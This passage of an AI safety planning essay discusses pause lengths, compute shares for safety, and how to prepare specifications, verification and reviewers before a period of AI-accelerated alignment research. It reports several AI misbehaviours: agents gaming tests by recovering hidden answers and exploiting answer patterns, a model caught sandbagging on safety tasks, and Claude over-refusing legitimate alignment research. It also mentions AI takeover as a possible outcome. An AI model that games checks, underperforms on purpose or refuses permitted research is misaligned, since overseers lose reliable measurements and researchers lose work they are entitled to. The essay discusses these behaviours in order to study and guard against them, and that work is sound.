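- Astral Codex Ten adds that the world remains exposed to other dangers that AI could help prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

A month of delay is worth less as an agreement ages, because each of these risks grows. Waiting becomes much less dangerous again once people have handed final control to AI systems that they have good reason to trust. According to the same post, if those systems then said that superintelligence would not be safe until 2100, people should wait until 2100.

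Some people want a delay of more than a decade. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms improve, which he thought would often gain 15 to 30 years. Another reader wanted to use a long delay to make people more intelligent before they attempt alignment. One of the scenario's authors answered that raising intelligence across the whole population would take at least 30 years. Alignment research by AI systems would do little to shorten a plan like this, since its length depends on how quickly people can change.

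The opposing view is that a short pause with abundant AI labor could achieve a great deal. If safety work goes ten times faster, a two-month pause produces as much as 20 months at the ordinary pace, and on some problems most of the progress comes early. In the larger of the two week-long projects by Chen and colleagues, for example, agents made no progress after the third day. A decade at the same speed-up would produce 1,200 months of ordinary safety work, but nobody knows how much of that would still be useful.

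This view is strongest for work that a computer can score, and weaker for judgments about whether an AI is safe to rely on, because people need time to understand the evidence. The roadmap does not claim that a short pause would be enough. It says that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of its own plan, and Greenblatt says that buying more time would be highly preferable to a rushed handoff. The roadmap plans for a few months on the view that a company is unlikely to get more, whereas Plan A assumes that governments can.

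### Whether companies will spend the compute on safety

All these calculations assume that someone uses the time for safety research. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, doubts that companies will devote compute to it. If they don't, even a long lead produces little, because AI researchers can't run experiments without compute.

The available figures give his doubt some support. Safety work took up about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's leaders talk about these risks more than most, and they were not pausing at the time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its numbers would shift if developers coordinated to slow down, a situation no company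 has yet faced.

A real shift of compute to safety could make a large difference. If safety's share rose from 6% to 60% during a pause, and the pace of safety research varied with the square root of its compute, safety work would go about 3.2 times faster. In the worst case in the earlier table, with *s* at 3 and *f* at 10, an 18-day pause would then produce 5.7 months of ordinary safety work instead of 1.8.

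Slowing capabilities research doesn't guarantee such a shift. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies slow down by moving compute out of capabilities research. Companies would also publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In their example, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. A company that did this would gain time, but its safety researchers might have few more chips than before.

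The proposal could even take compute away from some safety research. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, including work that also improves safety. They do this because a company could otherwise label almost anything as safety. But a company that has to cut its capabilities share to 20% might cut some useful alignment work too.

They estimate that strict auditing could limit the error in such figures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. An auditor could then easily confirm a fall from 66% to 20%. But if the error is 6% of all compute, the auditor might not be able to tell whether a company had kept its promise to double safety research from 4% to 8%.

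## What to prepare before the window opens

A day of work inside the window can be worth many ordinary days, so people gain time by doing some of that work in the months before it opens. The best jobs to do early are those that will still be slow even with capable AI, because agents will finish the others in hours.

### How to choose what to do early

Suppose AI will make a job *s* times faster during the window, and work done now has a probability *p* of still being useful then. Each day that staff spend on the job beforehand saves, on average,

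window days saved = *p*/*s*

If a day in the window is worth *m* ordinary days, the early work is worthwhile when *m* × *p*/*s* is greater than 1. The values of *s* and *p* in the table are invented for illustration, and *m* is 10.

| Job | *s* | *p* | Window days saved per day of work | Worth in ordinary days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running small experiments | 100 | 50% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Writing task specifications | 4 | 60% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
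| Agreeing on compute and access | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Training reviewers | 1.5 | 90% | 0.6 | 6 |

On these figures, a day spent training reviewers is worth 120 times as much as a day spent on small experiments. The formula counts only jobs that would delay other work in the window, and it is sensitive to *s*, which could change suddenly.

### Which alignment work AI will make cheap

Cotton-Barratt reaches similar priorities by dividing alignment into empirical, conceptual and direct work. He compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering. He counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual work, although the people who run experiments usually do it and often find it the hardest part.

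He sees little reason to hurry the automation of experiments. Companies are already building agents to run capabilities experiments, and alignment experiments require almost the same skills. But if experiments are automated before AI can do good conceptual work, people will need to tell the agents which metrics are worth improving. He would therefore put more effort into developing those metrics.

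Recent tests support the first part of his argument. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight research problems typical of work at leading AI companies. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all the models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores have shown no such acceleration, so AI's efficiency is improving faster than the quality of its results.

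Sherburn's models did not choose the problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The agents matched the research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than the *TASTE* result, because a proposal can be good without resembling what people published.

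Cotton-Barratt also proposes helping AI get better at conceptual research by collecting training data, building benchmarks, and designing software that gets more out of existing models. He thinks a developer that could automate conceptual research well would be close to solving alignment, because the AI could then prepare the other two kinds of work. He thinks the effort would probably be good overall but calls it "somewhat fraught", since the same ability could contribute to dangerous technologies.

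Direct alignment work needs the system that is being aligned, so people can't finish it before the window opens. But they can decide in advance how AI will check training data and monitor the system during training, then try that plan on current models.

### Task specifications

The table sets out a full example of a task specification, which mostly follows the deception task in Anthropic's second experiment with automated researchers.

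| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, less likely to say something it believes to be false when a user pressures it |
| Score | The share of the gap to perfect honesty that a method closes on each of three parts of MASK, a public honesty test, combined as a geometric mean |
| Data | Public datasets and the model's own answers |
| Held-out test | DeceptionBench, which gives the model different reasons to deceive; agents never see its questions |
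| Capability check | 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 math problems and 200 instruction-following prompts |
| Compute budget | About 30 minutes of training on one GPU per method, and up to 48 hours for five agents |
| Record | A short paper describing the method, which the agent writes before training and cannot change afterwards |
| Grounds for disqualification | Using test data, copying a larger model, running code that differs from the paper, or failing the capability check |
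| Confirmation | Staff retrain the winner with three random seeds, try it on a model 4.5 times as large and have another AI attempt to provoke deception in conversation |

MASK distinguishes lying from ignorance. A tester first asks a neutral question, such as what the capital of Australia is, and then applies pressure, perhaps by offering a tip for a different answer. A model that says Canberra at first and Sydney under pressure has contradicted its own belief, while one that says Sydney both times is only mistaken.

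A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the three gaps scores 40% under the geometric mean, compared with 57% under the ordinary average.

Retraining with three seeds goes beyond what Anthropic required of its agents. It guards against agents that resubmit an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

#### Setting the capability check

Anthropic rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any capability test fell entirely below the original model's. The tests had so few questions that this check caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods for all ten alignment failures passed, even though they all made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

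A confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drop in capability half as large takes four times as many questions. Whoever writes the specification should decide beforehand how much lost capability is acceptable and choose the number of questions to match. Otherwise staff may find out during the window that the winning method has damaged the model, and have to run the search again.

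#### Fixing the measure and leaving the method open

The example doesn't tell agents how to reduce deception, because in the study by Wen and colleagues, prescribed workflows hurt the agents' performance, while varied, vague directions helped. The ready-made list of ideas did badly partly because agents wasted compute on the many ideas that sounded principled but failed in practice. A specification can therefore suggest several starting points, but it should let agents drop them.

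A detailed plan can work when people already know how to do the task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the safety startup Resolution translated a large mathematical result, the resolution of singularities, into a form a computer can check. A researcher and agents wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature and divided the job into small steps. Other agents carried it out in about a week, writing some 600,000 lines of code at an estimated cost of $135,000. The plan could be this exact because the proof already existed. Nobody can write out the steps in advance for a search such as the one for a way to reduce deception.

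#### How long specifications take

The earlier example of 1,000 projects allowed three person-days per specification, which seems plausible when good tests exist. Anthropic's team read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before including it, to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behavior. In the 1,000-project example, writing the specifications early removed up to 60 working days from the window.

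Many safety concerns don't have a good test yet. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck is turning a vague concern into a precise question. His example is deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Researchers have to define it well enough to be sure that a test measures it. His team had not found the right precise questions for three of its five research agendas. He expected AI to perhaps double the speed of this work, with no larger speedup before about September 2027. At that pace, a concern that takes a team six months to define today would still take three months in the window.

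Specifications also go out of date. Anthropic used only tests on which the untrained model scored between 5% and 90%, because agents can improve little on a test that is too easy or too hard. A new model may already score 95% on the same tests. It is safer to write the data rules and grounds for disqualification so that staff can replace the model and the tests without starting again.

### Verification methods

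A specification is only as useful as the tests that check it, and agents will look for ways to pass those tests without meeting the specification. Preparing verification means building measures and environments that agents can't alter, and test sets they haven't seen.

The agents that Wen and colleagues studied submitted predictions, and some used those submissions to work out hidden answers. In the second experiment, agents instead submitted a trained model, which a separate program tested. The held-out data was stored under a different user account that the agents couldn't read, and they received only overall scores. This setup makes individual answers much harder to recover, and staff can build it and attack it themselves before the window opens.

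Held-out questions also need to come from a different source. On the math problems used by Wen and colleagues, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct. Methods that exploited such patterns also did well on the harder held-out problems, because those had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend a final test on new datasets.

A fresh test matters even if nobody cheats. Suppose half the variance in scores among methods comes from real differences in quality and half from luck, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, half of the winner's lead over the typical method is then luck and will disappear on an independent test. A systematic flaw is worse because a new test with the same flaw will confirm the result.

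Many existing safety tests may be too similar to provide independent evidence. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the results of 192 models on eight benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. Short tests would let agents try more ideas in a day, but an agent could overfit ten questions more easily than a thousand. It would make sense to use the short tests to screen ideas and the full ones to confirm the results.

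#### A proposed benchmark for safety research

In November, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) called for a large benchmark of AI systems' skill at safety research. Its tasks would have numerical scores that anyone can verify, and could include finding a hidden flaw in a model, resisting jailbreaks, or improving a small model's behavior through further training. Smaller benchmarks, such as AuditBench for alignment audits, cover parts of this, but the comprehensive one does not exist yet.

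If researchers built the benchmark before the window, they would know which tasks to give to which models as soon as a new model arrived. The benchmark might also reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. A model that does well on capabilities research but poorly on safety tasks of similar difficulty would deserve investigation. But a model that recognizes the benchmark could do its best there and sandbag elsewhere, so a good score is weaker evidence against sandbagging than a suspicious score is for it.

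The proposal also has limits, which frmsaul acknowledges. People still have to decide which numbers to improve, and some questions are hard to turn into scores, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. Better safety researchers could also speed up capabilities, though frmsaul expects this effect to be small because so much talent and money already go into capabilities.

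Cotton-Barratt raises the more serious problem that developers might know more about how to train an aligned system than about how to measure whether it is aligned. In that case, letting agents optimize the best available measure could produce a worse system than following the developers' best guess about training, and more agents would produce it sooner. This is a reason to spend scarce staff time developing a few measures and having several people try to break them, even if that leaves some agents without work.

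Adapting an existing test may take days, while building a new one probably takes weeks or months. Having the test ready before the window opens lets agents begin without that wait. It also avoids some of the later delay when people discover that agents can use shortcuts to score well on a leaderboard.

### Trusted evaluation

Work that can't be checked with a score needs people who can judge it and people who know when to rely on an AI's judgment. Preparing both groups takes experts' time.

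#### Expert-scored tests of AI judgment

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't settle. In the largest, a model rates arguments against a stated position, on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and its ratings are compared with those of experts. Another checks for inconsistencies, such as considering two events together more likely than one of them alone. The third has 407 questions on decision theory.

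In August, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that noise in the human ratings limits the best possible score to about 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the test of arguments to start becoming less useful around August 2027, as models approach that limit. People planning for a later window will need harder material.

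Expert judgments are slow to collect. The test of arguments contains 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. If each rating took 15 minutes, to pick a figure for illustration, the total would be 535 hours, or 67 working days. The researchers also had four to six people independently rate about 50 arguments and then discuss them for seven to eight hours in total. Agents can generate new arguments to rate, but they can't supply an independent human opinion.

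TASTE, the test of research proposals, needed similar care. Researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments in which researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. If each pair counts as one right or wrong answer, Fable 5's score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. Halving the margin would take about 370 pairs. A group that waits until the window to collect those pairs would have its reviewers building the test when it needs them to review.

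Both tests measure agreement with experts, who may share a misconception. They help most in deciding which models can sort results for human review and least in deciding whether people can stop reviewing, which requires tests like those for a handoff.

#### Trained reviewers and rehearsals

Reviewers can practice on finished projects with planted errors. They learn what mistakes agents make, and the group learns who is good at finding them. If practice makes the 50 reviewers in the earlier example a quarter faster, they can review 1,000 results in 16 working days instead of 20, and will review later batches faster too.

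A rehearsal would test the whole procedure instead of one reviewer's skill. Staff could take a set of old results, including an important one that turns out to be wrong, from first submission to a mock release decision under a deadline. This would show how long each round takes and whether someone has the authority to stop the release. It should also expose practical obstacles such as missing context and tools. Africa reports that these were the main obstacles for Anthropic's staff when they tried to have AI do as much of their work as possible. They responded with shared documents and better tooling, which any safety team could prepare early.

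A few rehearsals might take weeks, while training a person to judge unfamiliar alignment research could take years. Africa would therefore stop funding people mainly to carry out experiments and instead support experienced researchers who are good at choosing research directions, though he has low confidence in the advice about hiring them.

### Compute and access promised in advance

Ready specifications don't help a team that has to wait for chips. Suppose the team has 1,000 specifications the size of the deception example. Each one takes five agents 48 hours, with one GPU per agent, which is 240 GPU-hours, so all 1,000 need 240,000 GPU-hours.

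| GPUs available | Time to run all 1,000 searches |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 days |
| 500 | 20 days |
| 50 | 200 days |

At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, the total cost would be about $5.3 million. Larger models need far more chips. One of Anthropic's week-long projects used 96 GPUs, so running a thousand such projects at once would take 96,000 GPUs for a week.

A useful commitment of compute to safety research would specify an amount and a duration, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge did. For a safety window, the developer also needs to say what triggers the transfer of compute to the safety team, such as an internal estimate that AI has tripled the speed of research labor. Without a trigger, the safety team has to argue that the window has opened while other teams are competing for the same chips.

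Access to models also needs to be arranged in advance. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 unless Anthropic gives them that early version. Africa also mentions that Claude refused too much legitimate alignment research at the UK AI Security Institute. An agreement could therefore specify early copies, access to the models' internal activity, and versions that will carry out safety experiments.

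Negotiating this may take months, and AI does little to shorten it, because managers, lawyers and security staff have to agree. The commitment may also fail, because a company that is losing its lead will be tempted to take the chips back. This is why *p* for this job was only 50% in the first table. Publishing the terms and letting an auditor check them would make going back on the commitment harder.

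### Whether to do the research itself now

These preparations leave open how much alignment research people should do before the window. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways to think about it. In the additive model,

total research = human research + AI research

If people produce 10 units of work before the window and AI produces 1,000 during it, doubling the human work raises the total by only 1%. Someone who expects a ratio like this would concentrate on getting safe work out of AI, or on gaining time.

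In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge what AI does, so

useful research = human understanding × AI labor

A 10% improvement in understanding then makes all of the AI's work 10% more useful, which is worth 100 units in the same example. The post suggests that experience gained today could be worth ten times as much in research output later. It also favors ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI won't make obsolete.

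#### What the experiments suggest

Anthropic's second experiment gives some support to the additive view, since starting from human experts' ideas did not improve the agents' results. On crisp tasks, current agents don't seem to need an expert to suggest a direction.

But all the agents had read the same human literature, whether or not they started from an expert's idea. Of the methods they proposed for reducing sycophancy, 98% followed an approach from a 2023 paper. In a single trial, removing the literature review cut the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Publishing research early may therefore help agents, even when advice during the run adds nothing. The trial is only suggestive, and agents might have found the 2023 approach without the paper.

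None of this tests work that people have to judge. The multiplicative view is more plausible for that work, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a subject can't tell which results to use. One reader of the post wrote that language models were useful to him only on questions he could almost answer himself, since he could then recognize a wrong answer.

#### Studying the problem or improving oversight

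Another reader accepted that human judgment limits the use of AI but questioned how to respond. Someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem can study that problem or work on scalable oversight, which lets developers use stronger models at the same risk. The reader expected work on oversight to help more, because it helps with every safety problem at once and he thought the need for expert supervisors would not last long.

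One objection to comparing plans at "the same risk" is that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, so the phrase has no clear meaning without basic scientific progress on the problem. A possible answer is that a developer only needs to compare particular plans for using a model, and could call two plans equally risky if its safety team was equally worried about both. That is good enough for choosing between plans, but any mistake the team makes about both carries over into the comparison. Better oversight probably helps more at the start of a window, when control is the main limit, while deeper understanding matters more once agents produce work that only specialists can follow.

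The same discussion produced a sensible list of problems to work on early: those that stand in the way of using AI safely for research, those that AI will not speed up much (such as conceptual questions and policy), and those that a few years of effort could turn into problems AI can speed up. If a year of theory turns a vague question into a precise conjecture, agents may be able to tackle it in hours during the window. In the formula at the start, such work raises *s* for everything that follows.

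A team could spend six months building a large engineering tool now, or spend two weeks specifying it and later have agents build it in a few days. Building it now makes sense only if people need the tool in the meantime.

#### When practice misleads

The systems that people worry about don't exist yet, so experiments have to use today's models as stand-ins. Some safety researchers run these experiments mainly as practice. They don't take the exact results very seriously, but they expect to learn which methods to try first, build reusable tools and find out who is good at what. They would willingly spend months on this now to save days in the window.

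Critics worry that people will take uninformative experiments seriously. An ideal reasoner could give such an experiment no weight, but a team that has spent a year on one will probably start the window too confident in its conclusions, which could be worse than starting with no view.

Suppose that one of ten methods works on the new model and that each takes three days to test. If the team tests them in random order, it finds the right one after 5.5 tests on average, or 16.5 days. If earlier experiments rank the right method second, the team finds it in 6 days, saving 10.5 days on average. If they rank it ninth, the search takes 27 days, 10.5 longer than the random average. The earlier experiments are therefore worthwhile as a guide only if good rankings are more common than bad ones.

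The greater danger is that a team under time pressure skips the test because the method worked on an older model. Staff can guard against this by listing, with each early result, what has to be true of a new model for the result to hold and which experiment would check it. Agents could then rerun all the listed experiments on the first day the new model is available.
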